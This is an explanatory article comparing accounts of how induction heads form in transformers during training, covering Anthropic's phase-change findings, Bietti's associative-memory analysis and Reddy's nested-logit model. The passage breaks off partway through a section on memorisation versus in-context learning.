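# How induction heads form during training: Alberto Bietti's account compared with those of Anthropic, Gautam Reddy and Aaditya Singh

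## Induction heads and the phase change that Anthropic reported

An induction head is a small part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described induction heads in 2021. A year later they reported that the heads appear quite suddenly early in training, at the same time as most of a model's ability to use earlier text, but they did not explain why. Three other lines of research have since looked for an explanation in much smaller models: Alberto Bietti and coauthors in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Gautam Reddy (2023), and Aaditya Singh with several groups of colleagues (2023 to 2025).

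### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At every position it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the loss is almost zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, to reduce this loss over billions of tokens.

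The model first converts each token into a vector, which every layer then reads and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. MLP layers process each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel.

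A head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. It scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of that position's key with the current position's query, and a softmax turns all the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The head then writes the weighted sum of the values into the residual stream at the current position. Separate matrices therefore determine which positions the head attends to and what information it moves from them. An induction head has to do both matching (finding the right earlier position) and copying (passing the content of that position to the output).

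Elhage and colleagues also worked out what the smallest transformers can do. A transformer with no attention layer can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". This is in-weights learning, because the association is stored in the weights and is the same for every text. One attention layer adds patterns of the form "A … B C", where an earlier A changes the odds that C follows B, but these patterns are also fixed in the weights. In-context learning means using information in the current input to predict better, without changing the weights. For example, a model can predict a surname invented for a novel when it appears again, even though the weights store no association for that name.

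### The induction circuit on one sequence

Take the sequence A B C A, where the next token is B, and number the positions 1 to 4.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. The residual stream at position 2 then encodes both the current token, B, and the previous token, A. In a later layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the part of the residual stream that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at position 2 also encodes A. Because this key matches the query, the head puts most of its attention on position 2 and copies B to the output, which raises the probability of B. The mechanism does not depend on which tokens A and B are.

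A single ordinary attention layer cannot do the same. Its keys come directly from the tokens, so the score between positions 4 and 2 depends only on their tokens, A and B. To single out position 2, the score would have to depend on the token *before* B, and no earlier layer has carried that information there. The head could attend to position 1, which also holds A, but it could only copy A from there.

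### What Olsson and colleagues measured

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported the observations from which the later accounts all start. The team followed 34 transformers through training, one run each, from one-layer models without MLP layers up to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They also carried out more than 50,000 ablations, in which they removed a single attention head and recorded what changed.

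Anthropic's researchers measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The more a model gains from the extra context, the larger the gap. To find induction heads, they fed the models a sequence of random tokens, repeated once, and calculated each head's prefix-matching score, which is the share of its attention that went to the token that followed the current token's first appearance. Random tokens suit this test because associations stored in the weights can't help predict them.

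In models with more than one layer, the gap in loss between tokens 50 and 500 was under 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion and hardly changed after that. Nats are the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and a gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump there, the only stretch where it was not convex. Olsson and colleagues named this window the phase change. In large models it comes perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training. The small models, which were trained on about 10 billion tokens, changed at roughly 1 to 3 billion.

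After the phase change, the models were much better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, which repeats the name. They were worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", as one would expect from induction heads, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

All this is correlation, and two interventions go further. In the "smeared key" experiment, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

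k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The mixing does what a previous-token head would do, so a single layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise never show much in-context learning, acquired it, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that changing when the circuit can form tests whether its formation brings about the ability, whereas removing a head from a finished model shows only that the finished model needs it.

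The other intervention was ablation. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads improved the in-context score, which is a difference between two losses. A head that helps with ordinary prediction lowers the loss at tokens that context could also have predicted, so removing it leaves more for context to contribute.

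Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, since the cost grows faster than model size. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

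They add some suggestive examples for large models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, heads that pass the test on random tokens also match words across English, French and German, or put about 65% of their attention on earlier lines of the same abstract category. But they saved only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, against 200 for the small ones, so a coincidence in time is weaker evidence there. They also name a rival explanation that seems hard to dismiss. The phase change may be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one of several results, and the others might account for much of the improvement.

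The score is also oddly flat after the phase change. A two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model both reach about 0.4 nats. The large model predicts better at every token position, but it gains most of its advantage in the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues point out that a constant gap could easily hide new mechanisms when the baseline is improving.

### What the 2022 study left open

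The study has no explanation of why the change is abrupt, and it does not establish the order in which the parts form. Olsson and colleagues did look for an outside trigger and found none in the training schedule or the choice of dataset. (In the small models the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the change, so the schedule is not perfectly clean.)

The order matters because the two heads depend on each other. An induction head has nothing to match on until a previous-token head has written something, and that output doesn't help with repeated text until a later head uses it. Training proceeds by small changes that each lower the loss, so if neither head helps alone, it is hard to see how training produces both. In late 2026 Barez and colleagues still list candidate theories for such transitions. One is that training lingers near a series of saddle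 points, where the loss is almost flat but can still be lowered in some direction. They note that nobody has fully established the connection to attention heads in realistic transformers.

### Later tests in language-model training

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens turns out to depend on how Anthropic trained its models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B, the number of sequences in one update of the weights, from 4 to 512, and the context size C, the number of tokens in a sequence, from 4 to 2,048. They added larger models of their own and the public Pythia models, up to 7 billion parameters. A regression then gave the number of training tokens N at which induction heads start to form:

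N ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Predicted and observed values correlate at 0.986. Model size was the only predictor that made no significant difference, which fits Anthropic's finding that small and large models change at a similar point. The formula gives about 46 million tokens when each update uses 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and about 800 million when each uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

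The formula does less well on Anthropic's own small models. Anthropic trained them on about a million tokens per update, in sequences of 8,192, and for these settings the formula gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens instead of 1 to 3 billion. The miss may not mean much, because those sequences are longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues trained on, and the formula has no term for a slowly rising learning rate. Still, it suggests treating the formula as a good fit within its range and not as a law.

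The training text affects how fast induction heads grow and whether they form at all. When Aoyama and colleagues changed only the share of passages containing a repeated pair of tokens, the heads began to form at about the same time but grew at different speeds. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, they did not form. In another 60 models, the researchers separately varied how often A returned after an earlier pair A B and how reliably B then followed it. Reliability had more than twice the effect of frequency. When B followed only one time in ten, induction heads never formed, however often A returned.

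A harder test of the 2022 hypothesis is to stop rewarding copying during training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. One was trained normally. For the other, HAPAX, they excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair already present in the context, that is, every token an induction head could have predicted. These tokens made up 31.7% of the data.

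The HAPAX model was much worse at copying, ending up 66% less accurate than the ordinary model on repeated random sequences. After 5,000 steps, a control model with equally many tokens masked at random scored 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX, so the number of masked tokens did not cause the drop. Only one of HAPAX's 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with twelve in the ordinary model, and that head developed gradually over 1,800 steps, with no phase change.

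Yet the HAPAX model could still learn from examples in its prompt when the answer was not there to copy, as in naming the capital of Egypt after seeing those of Greece and China. Over 34 tasks of this kind it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues made sure that the right answer never appeared among the examples, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. These scores are low, and HAPAX did much worse than the ordinary model on three sentence-level tasks, averaging 9.4% against 39.2% under the standard prompts. The experiment is fairly convincing evidence that these abilities do not need the sudden phase change, but because some copying survived, it cannot rule out that they need some induction heads.

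The same study casts doubt on the 2022 measure. Şahin and colleagues recomputed the gap between tokens 50 and 500 using only texts where copying could predict neither token. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and the two models became statistically indistinguishable. So the rise from 0.15 to 0.4 nats seems to have come mostly from copying. Work on fully trained models is consistent with this. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) distinguish induction heads from function-vector heads, which signal what task the examples illustrate. They find that function-vector heads matter more for learning from a few examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that these heads emerge later than induction heads in models with 3 billion parameters.

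Şahin and colleagues also found a hint about the order in which the heads form. Previous-token information is useful for more than induction, such as piecing together words that the tokenizer has split, so a previous-token head could form first because of these other uses. They took the output of an early layer with such heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, still random heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but it means a few heads are slightly biased towards matching before training, which would ease the chicken-and-egg problem.

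Induction heads that form early do not necessarily last. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked three public models of about a billion active parameters and found induction heads within roughly the first 2% of training. But the set of heads that passed the test then overlapped by only about a third with the set at the end. Some strong early heads had weakened and other heads had become induction heads late in training, changes that a flat in-context score does not show.

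The simplest explanation for the abruptness of the change would be that the right data happened to arrive at the right moment. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) checked this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, using Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate from gradients how much each training sample strengthens or weakens a chosen head. They then removed or duplicated the most influential samples, at most a tenth of the total, and retrained the models. Removing these samples delayed the induction heads and duplicating them sped the heads up, while doing the same to random samples had no such effect. The influential samples were full of repetition, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows and even strings of gibberish.

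The in-context score changed along with the heads, and Chen and colleagues take this as direct causal evidence for the 2022 hypothesis. But their score is a close variant of Olsson's, so after the HAPAX result it is safer to treat this as evidence about copying.

The result on timing is clearer. The influential samples were spread evenly over training, with no cluster at the jump. Chen and colleagues replaced those in the critical window, steps 1,400 to 1,500, with influential samples from earlier or later, and the heads still developed. They did so even when 95% of the samples in the window contributed nothing to the update. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model accumulates a steady signal until it crosses a threshold. This rules out the lucky-data explanation, but a threshold describes the jump more than it explains it. If the data's influence is even throughout training, the abruptness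 has to come from how the weights respond.

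## Bietti's account: weight matrices that learn to store pairs

Alberto Bietti and coauthors studied a transformer simple enough that they could write down in advance what each weight matrix should contain. *Birth of a Transformer* tracks those contents through training and proposes a solution to the chicken-and-egg problem. The last part of the circuit can learn something useful while the earlier parts are still random, and the earlier parts can then learn from it.

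### Shakespeare with planted pairs

Bietti and colleagues counted how often each character follows another in a small Shakespeare corpus with 65 distinct characters. They generated sequences of 256 characters by drawing each next character according to those counts. The counts are a global bigram, a next-token statistic that holds in every sequence, so a model can store it in its weights.

The researchers added exceptions to these sequences. Each sequence has a few trigger tokens, and each trigger has an output token that always follows it within that sequence. The pairing changes from one sequence to the next, so "k" may follow every "a" in one and "e" every "a" in another. The model can only guess the output token the first time a trigger appears, but after that it can predict it correctly every time by using the token that followed the trigger earlier in the sequence. In some runs the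 triggers were the same few characters throughout training, and in others the researchers drew new triggers for every sequence.

Two-layer transformers predicted the repeated output tokens with more than 99% accuracy when the triggers were fixed and reached 95% when they were random. One-layer transformers reached about 55%. This fits the earlier argument that a single ordinary attention layer cannot perform induction.

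### A matrix as a list of pairs

An associative memory is a weight matrix that works as a lookup table. Take vectors x₁, x₂, … and partners y₁, y₂, …, all of length one and nearly orthogonal, which means that the dot product of any two is close to zero. Random vectors with many dimensions have this property. Now add up the outer products:

W = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + y₃x₃ᵀ + …

Each term maps its own x to the paired y and maps any vector orthogonal to that x to zero. Multiplying W by x₃ therefore gives y₃ plus a little noise from the other terms.

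Multiplying a vector by a random matrix gives a new vector that is nearly orthogonal to the original, so a position can hold both "this token is B" and "the token before it was A" without the two getting mixed up.

Write e(k) for the vector that represents token k at the input, u(k) for the vector that raises the score of k at the output, and pₜ for the vector of position t. The first layer copies tokens through a random matrix R, and the second layer through another, V. An induction circuit then needs three memories:

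| Matrix | Target | What it pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer keys | Σₜ pₜ pₜ₋₁ᵀ | Each position with the next one |
| Second-layer keys | Σₖ e(k) (R e(k))ᵀ, over the triggers | "k came just before" with "k is here now" |
| Output matrix | Σᵥ u(v) (V e(v))ᵀ, over all tokens | A copied token with its own output score |

In the sequence D A B C A, A is a trigger and B is its output. In the first layer, the query at position 3 contains p₃. The key matrix turns the p₂ at position 2 into p₃, so position 3 attends to position 2 and copies A as R e(A). Position 3 now holds e(B) and R e(A). In the second layer, the query at position 5 contains e(A), and the key matrix turns the R e(A) at position 3 into e(A). Position 5 therefore attends to position 3 and copies B as V e(B). The output matrix turns V e(B) into u(B), which raises the score of B.

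The stored pairs also have to be strong. If the right position scored 1 and the 255 others scored 0, the softmax at position 256 would give the right position only about 1% of the attention.

To make these memories easy to inspect, Bietti and colleagues trained only the three matrices in the table and one linear feed-forward layer for the global bigrams. They kept the token, position and output vectors, as well as R and V, at their random starting values, and set the query matrices to the identity.

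The drawback is that the model has only one way to build the circuit. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes twelve runs of a three-layer transformer on in-context bigrams, each from a different random start. Three induction circuits compete in that transformer, and one dominates in each run.

### Which matrix learns first

Because the pairs that each matrix should store are known, a simple probe can measure how many it has learned. For each pair, the probe multiplies the matrix by one vector and checks whether the result matches that vector's partner better than any other candidate. The share of pairs that pass is a progress measure, a quantity that tracks a hidden part of the mechanism as it forms.

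In their main experiment, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer and trained only on the output tokens that the context made predictable. They froze some matrices for the first 300 steps and let the others learn. With the output matrix frozen, the two key matrices learned nothing. The output matrix quickly learned its pairs while both key matrices were still random, but accuracy stayed poor. The second-layer keys learned more easily with the first layer frozen than the first-layer keys did with the second layer frozen.

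The model learns from the top down, starting with the output matrix, then second-layer attention, then first-layer attention. The stages are not strictly separate, since the two key matrices did best when they trained together. The evidence that the output matrix comes first is stronger than the evidence for the order of the two attention layers, because the key matrices could not learn at all without the output matrix, whereas the second layer only learned more easily than the first.

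When Bietti and colleagues trained the whole model on all tokens, it learned the global bigrams much earlier than the induction head. The output matrix also improved early, but this did little for in-context predictions until the key matrices, which learned more slowly, had improved too.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, explain why the model learns the global part first. They changed the data so that, half the time, a fixed noise token replaces the sequence's own output token after the trigger. Their two-layer model learned to predict the noise token within a few steps and only then, more slowly, developed an induction head. The model stored the noise association and the induction mechanism in different places. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer from the trained model, it gave the correct output token a probability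 of about 0.98.

They attribute this to noise in the gradients. A feed-forward layer receives input only from the current position, so after a trigger it gets the same clean input every time. An untrained attention layer passes on an average of the whole context, in which the useful signal is weak. In a simplified one-layer version, Chen, Bruna and Bietti proved that the feed-forward layer can learn the noise token from a number of samples that grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size N. Attention needs on the order of N samples.

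They saw a similar order in the saved checkpoints of Pythia-1B. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the model predicted "the" from about the tenth step but began to prefer the right name only after about 2,000. The parallel is suggestive, but "the" is far more common than any name, so frequency alone might explain much of the delay.

The two kinds of knowledge then have to be combined. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, worked this out for a transformer whose weights they set by hand to the target memories. If the last token is q, the score of a candidate v is approximately

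log π(v | q) + τ × (share of earlier q's that v followed)

Here π is the global bigram and τ is the strength of the output memory. Suppose the global bigram gives v a probability of 1% after q and gives another token 50%. The other token's logit then starts 3.9 higher, so even if v followed q every time in this context, the model predicts v over that token only if τ is larger than 3.9. A model can therefore have a working induction head and still predict the token that the global bigram favors.

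### One gradient step at a time

Theorem 3 of *Birth of a Transformer* is an attempt to prove that gradients produce these memories. It covers sequences in which a trigger q appears twice, once earlier in the context and once at the end, and the model has to predict what follows. It assumes unlimited data and exactly orthogonal vectors. Each of the three matrices gets one gradient step, from the top down.

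It helps to know what a single step does. If an output matrix starts at zero and all N answers are equally likely, the step adds

(η/N) Σₖ u(k) (x̄ₖ − x̄)ᵀ

where η is the learning rate, x̄ₖ is the average input over sequences whose answer is k, and x̄ is the average over all sequences. So the step stores, for each answer, whatever sets its inputs apart from the rest.

The output matrix learns first. Attention is still uniform, so the matrix receives an average over all T tokens of the context. Any given token appears about T/N times by chance, but the correct answer appears one extra time because it followed the first trigger. The chance occurrences cancel out in the difference x̄ₖ − x̄, which therefore points towards token k with a strength of about 1/T. One gradient step is enough to store the pair for every token. The model still predicts badly, because it has learned only a slight preference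 for tokens that appear in the context.

With that preference in place, the loss falls if the second layer attends more to the position that holds the answer. The first layer still attends uniformly, so each position contains an average of the tokens up to that point. The trigger q is missing from this average before its first occurrence. Its share is relatively large right afterwards, where the answer is, and shrinks as later tokens are added. The gradient step on the second-layer keys therefore pairs the presence of q in a position's average with q as the current token.

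The last step trains the first layer. Since the second layer now attends to traces of the trigger, the loss falls further if the position after the trigger holds a sharper copy of it. The step therefore strengthens attention from each position t to position t − 1, in proportion to how often the first trigger sits at t − 1. This order of learning resolves the chicken-and-egg problem in the model, because uniform attention, though a very poor previous-token head, passes on enough information for the second layer to start learning.

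The theorem gives only a weak guarantee, because it requires a very large vocabulary. For the second-layer keys, the stated signal is of order 1/T and the stated error is of order T/N, so the vocabulary size N has to be far larger than T². In the experiments, T is 256 and N is 65, so T² is about 65,500 and the error term would be roughly a thousand times the signal. Bietti and colleagues call part of the bound crude, and the real error must be much smaller, since their models do learn, but this means the theorem does not explain why the experiments worked.

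The theorem also assumes a fixed order for training the matrices. It shows that this order is sufficient in an idealised setting, but ordinary training updates all the matrices at once and might proceed differently. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) removed this limitation in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. In their task, a model reads a list of n labelled items and then gives the label of one of them. They proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer whose weights all start at zero, training can change only 19 numbers. Experiments showed that only three of these grow large. One makes each label attend to its item, one makes the query attend to the right label, and one copies that label to the output.

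Muşat and colleagues then trained these three numbers simultaneously and proved that they always emerge top-down. The output number takes time proportional to n to learn, because the right label makes up about 1/n of the uniform average. The two attention numbers take time proportional to n². The proof also relies on idealisations, such as exactly orthogonal inputs and a question that always concerns the last item on the list. Still, it is much better evidence for the top-down order than Theorem 3, because the order results from the training instead of being imposed on it.

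It is less clear whether language models follow the same order. In both toy tasks, a previous-token head is useful only as part of the induction circuit. (In a bigram model the next character depends only on the current one, so earlier characters don't matter outside the planted pairs.) In real text such a head has other uses, as Şahin and colleagues point out, so it could form early and partly reverse the order. The top-down order seems well supported only for models that have nothing else to learn from the previous token.

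### How the data change the result

Bietti and colleagues found that the induction head forms more slowly when sequences have fewer triggers, when the fixed triggers are all rare characters, or when triggers are random instead of fixed. Their probes suggest that with few or rare triggers, the output matrix learns more slowly because there are fewer planted outputs to learn from. Random triggers seem to slow mainly the key matrices, which have to store pairs for many more tokens.

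Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), including Bietti, found in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* that induction is harder to learn when the trigger comes from a larger pool. Each sequence has a single trigger, so a larger pool splits the same amount of signal among more stored pairs. This is consistent with the earlier result, because more triggers within each sequence add signal. The larger pool corresponds to the random triggers of 2023, which also slowed learning.

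Kawata and colleagues mainly study whether an induction head forms at all. In each of their training sequences, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger, ℓ, equals the number between the two triggers, so the answer is at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger at position 2ℓ + 3. A model can get perfect training accuracy by memorising which answer position goes with each position of the second trigger, without matching the trigger itself. This shortcut fails on test sequences with unequal gaps.

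They analysed a one-layer transformer that receives the identity of each previous token as part of its input. After one gradient step its attention matrix is a sum of two associative memories, one that pairs positions and one that pairs triggers. Each value of ℓ needs its own pair of positions, so varied gaps spread the first memory thin. The trigger pair is the same for every ℓ and keeps its full strength. The balance depends on the ratio

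R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

where q_ℓ is the probability of gap ℓ. If all sequences have the same gap, R is 1. If the gaps are spread evenly from 3 to 8, it is about 0.27. The induction head wins when R is below a threshold of order one over the number of possible triggers, which means that a larger pool of triggers calls for more varied gaps. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, though the switch was less sharp.

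Position matters in the original model too. By Theorem 3, the strength of the memory that links position t to t − 1 is roughly P(t − 1)/t, where P(t − 1) is the probability that the first trigger is at t − 1. First triggers mostly come early, so late positions get very little signal. As this suggests, the probes found that the first layer learned its early positions much faster. Wang and Sato trained such a model on sequences of 256 tokens and found that it had failed to store most of the links beyond position 128, so it could miss a trigger that first appeared in the second half. They then replaced the absolute positions with relative ones, so that the model represented "one step back" the same way everywhere. With this change, the first layer stored over 90% of its links, and these worked at any position.

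### Stored pairs or a general rule

The circuit in *Birth of a Transformer* is the one that Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described, but the two groups identify it differently. Olsson's group examined how a head behaves on repeated random text, while Bietti's group uses recall probes to test the weights directly. These probes can detect that the output matrix has learned its pairs long before any head behaves like an induction head. However, they depend on token vectors that stay fixed, so they are hard to apply to a language model, where those vectors change throughout training.

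A larger difference is that Anthropic's rule works for any A and B, whereas the second-layer keys in Bietti's model with fixed triggers store pairs only for the few trigger characters. If another character repeats, the head has nothing to match it with. Such a head would fail Anthropic's test on most random tokens, even though it scores above 99% on its own task.

With random triggers, any character can be a trigger, so the list of stored pairs covers the whole vocabulary and is hard to tell from a general rule by its behavior. Muşat and colleagues make each item a new random vector, so no list could cover them all. The second layer instead learns a multiple of the identity matrix, which matches any vector with itself. The variety of the training data therefore seems to determine whether a model learns a few stored pairs or a general rule. A language model's training data contains repetitions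 of nearly every token in its vocabulary, which may be why Anthropic found heads that look general.

Even then, some dependence on particular tokens can remain. In Chen, Bruna and Bietti's experiments with noise, the second-layer head learned to skip the noise token when it followed a trigger and attended only to the correct outputs. With the relative positions that Wang and Sato introduced, the first layer stores "look one step back" separately for each token, so it fails on tokens that were missing from training. The version with absolute positions still works on those tokens.

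*Birth of a Transformer* also reports no phase change, only the "slower development" of the induction head after the global bigrams. Its theorem could not show an abrupt change, because each matrix takes only one gradient step. The analysis by Muşat and colleagues comes closer to showing one. The second layer learns slowly because uniform attention gives it only a weak signal. Once that layer is in place, the gradient on the first layer is strong, so the last part of the induction head forms quickly and the loss drops.

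## Reddy's account: three steps nested inside one another

Reddy had already proposed an explanation for the jump that Muşat and colleagues came close to deriving in 2025. In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2023), Reddy trained a small network in which an induction head appears suddenly, and condensed its training into a loss formula with three parameters. Two of the parameters each have no effect until another has grown, so training progresses slowly for a long time and then speeds up sharply.

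### A task with two solutions

Each of Reddy's sequences contains eight items, each followed by its label, and then a target item whose label the network has to predict. An item is a vector of 63 numbers that belongs to one of several hundred classes. Reddy drew a center for each class from a Gaussian distribution and made the items by adding a little noise to the centers. Each class has one of 32 labels and keeps it throughout training.

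At least one of the eight items belongs to the target's class, so the network can answer in two ways. It can memorise the label of every class (in-weights learning), or it can find the matching item in the sequence and copy its label (in-context learning). Bietti's planted pairs could be learned only in context.

The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier that turns the final vector at the target's position into probabilities for the 32 labels. A shallower classifier could not memorize all the classes. Each sequence starts at a random position, which favors rules such as "look one step back" over rules tied to particular positions.

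To test in-context learning, Reddy used items from newly drawn classes and gave each class one of the existing labels at random, so memorized labels could not help. In a second test, Reddy swapped the labels of familiar classes and counted how often the network gave the swapped label. The test for in-weights learning used sequences that almost never contained the target's class.

### A slow phase and a jump

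To study the timing, Reddy added training sequences with new classes, which the network could not solve by memorising. Accuracy on new classes rose slowly at first and then jumped to 100%. In the slow phase, the network learned to guess one of the labels in the sequence. Only eight of the 32 labels appear in each sequence, so this guess is right one time in eight rather than one in 32.

Reddy followed the process with four progress measures:

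| Progress measure | What it tracks | When it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Context-label accuracy | Probability that the network predicts a label present in the sequence | Slow phase |
| Target-labels association | Total second-layer attention from the target to the eight labels | Slow phase |
| Item-label association | First-layer attention from a token to the one before it | Jump |
| Target-item-label association | Second-layer attention from the target to the correct label | Jump |

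The last two are the signatures of a previous-token head and an induction head, and they rose together. The first two rose earlier, but that alone doesn't show that they caused the jump. Reddy considered three hypotheses. Guessing context labels might make the target attend to the labels, and that attention might then lead to the induction head. Attention to the labels might lead to the induction head by itself. Or guessing might lead to the induction head directly.

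Reddy tested the first two hypotheses with a reduced model that replaces the attention matrices with three numbers. β₁ sets how strongly each token attends to the one before it. α sets how strongly the target attends to a position where the copied previous token matches it, and β₂ sets how strongly the target attends to labels in general. Training these numbers and the classifier reproduced the jump. When Reddy fixed β₂ at zero, the target could no longer favor labels over items, but the jump still occurred. This rules out both hypotheses, at least for the reduced model.

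The "two-parameter" model in Reddy's abstract is the three-parameter model from the body of the paper, with β₂ fixed at zero. The remaining parameters, α and β₁, together describe the induction head.

To test the third hypothesis, Reddy reduced the number of labels to eight, so that every sequence contained all of them and guessing a label from the context gave no advantage. Only two of six runs then found the in-context solution, and the other four slowly settled into a worse one. With other numbers of pairs and labels, the full network likewise learned reliably only when there were more labels than pairs. These results support a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which learning to guess a context label makes an induction head much more likely to form but is not necessary.

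### How nesting makes a cliff

Reddy's loss formula keeps α and β₁ and replaces the whole classifier with one number, ξ, which measures how strongly an attended label raises its own score compared with other labels. The formula therefore has three parameters again, but not the same three as before. With N pairs in the sequence and L labels in total, it reads:

y = α × exp(β₁) / (exp(β₁) + N)

z = ξ × (exp(y) − 1) / (exp(y) + 2N)

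z′ = ξ × exp(y) / (exp(y) + 2N)

loss = log(1 + (N − 1) exp(−z) + (L − N) exp(−z′))

The fraction in the first line is the share of a label's first-layer attention that goes to the item before it. Multiplying this fraction by α gives y, the second-layer score of the correct label. The next two lines convert y into the correct label's lead over the other labels in the sequence (z) and over labels not in the sequence (z′). A score that feeds into a softmax is called a logit, and Reddy describes the formula as three nested logits because each one depends on the one before.

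All three parameters start at zero. With 8 pairs and 32 labels, the initial loss is log 32, or about 3.47, the same as for a blind guess. Changing α has no effect yet because ξ multiplies its contribution, and changing β₁ has no effect because α multiplies it. Only ξ has a nonzero gradient, and it is small, about 0.044. During this slow phase, ξ grows and the network rules out labels that are missing from the sequence. It still can't distinguish between the eight remaining labels, so the loss cannot fall below log 8, or about 2.08.

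A larger ξ makes the gradient for α steeper, and a larger α makes the gradient for β₁ steeper. Suppose α has reached 9 and ξ has reached 10. While first-layer attention is still uniform, y is 1, the correct label gets about 15% of the target's attention and the loss is 2.24. If the first layer then attends fully to the previous token, y rises to 9, the correct label gets 99.8% of the attention and the loss falls almost to zero. This sudden drop is the cliff, and gradient descent on the formula reproduces both it and the slow phase before it.

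When there are only as many labels as pairs, even ξ has no gradient at the start. The starting point is then a saddle, and small differences there lead training either to the in-context solution or to a worse one. This matches the split between the six runs.

The formula may also explain the threshold that Chen and colleagues inferred in the Pythia models, since a steady signal from the data could raise something like ξ until the loss becomes steep. However, Reddy tested the idea only in small networks and chose the formula to imitate the network instead of deriving it. Muşat and colleagues later supplied part of the derivation. They note that their three important numbers correspond exactly to β₁, α and ξ. When they trained only these and left out the other 16, the induction head formed slightly sooner.

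Reddy also points out that some models use the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and the output. This could align the classifier with the labels from the start and make the slow phase unnecessary.

### Which data favor copying

In-context learning increased and in-weights learning decreased when there were more classes, more variation within each class, or more items of the same class in each sequence (Reddy calls this last property burstiness). More classes and more variation make memorising slower, while burstiness gives the network more examples to copy from. Stephanie Chan and colleagues had found the same effects in 2022 with a 12-layer transformer and a standard set of labelled images. Reddy's two-parameter model reproduced all of these effects.

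These effects depend on copying being enough to solve the training task. When some training sequences were not guaranteed to contain the target's class, the network always ended up memorising, because copying could no longer bring the loss to zero. When Reddy also included sequences with new classes, the network learned both to copy and to memorise.

A Zipfian distribution, in which the class of rank k appears in proportion to 1/k, also produced both kinds of learning. The network memorised the common classes, while the many rare ones continued to favour learning in context. With a steeper distribution, the rare classes appeared too seldom to have this effect.

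Reddy's explanation is that in-context and in-weights learning proceed independently, at different speeds, until the loss is nearly zero. Once the in-context solution works, the loss is close to zero on every class, so in-weights learning stops. The 2023 experiments are consistent with this explanation but did not test it separately.

### A race between memorising and copying

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) turned this explanation into a theory with numerical predictions. Nguyen and Reddy put each item and its label into a single token, so the network needed only one attention layer and no previous-token head. The theory therefore covers matching and copying but not the dependence between two attention layers.

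Each sequence had 100 item-label pairs from a fixed training set of K pairs. The transformer memorised the set when K was well below about 10,000 and learned in context when K was well above it. Near the threshold, runs with different random starts did one or the other, with few in between.

An obvious explanation is that the network runs out of room to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy instead attribute the threshold to speed. In their simplified model, an MLP memorises labels while an attention head copies them, and the two scores add up. If w is the strength of copying and β the sharpness of matching, then early in training

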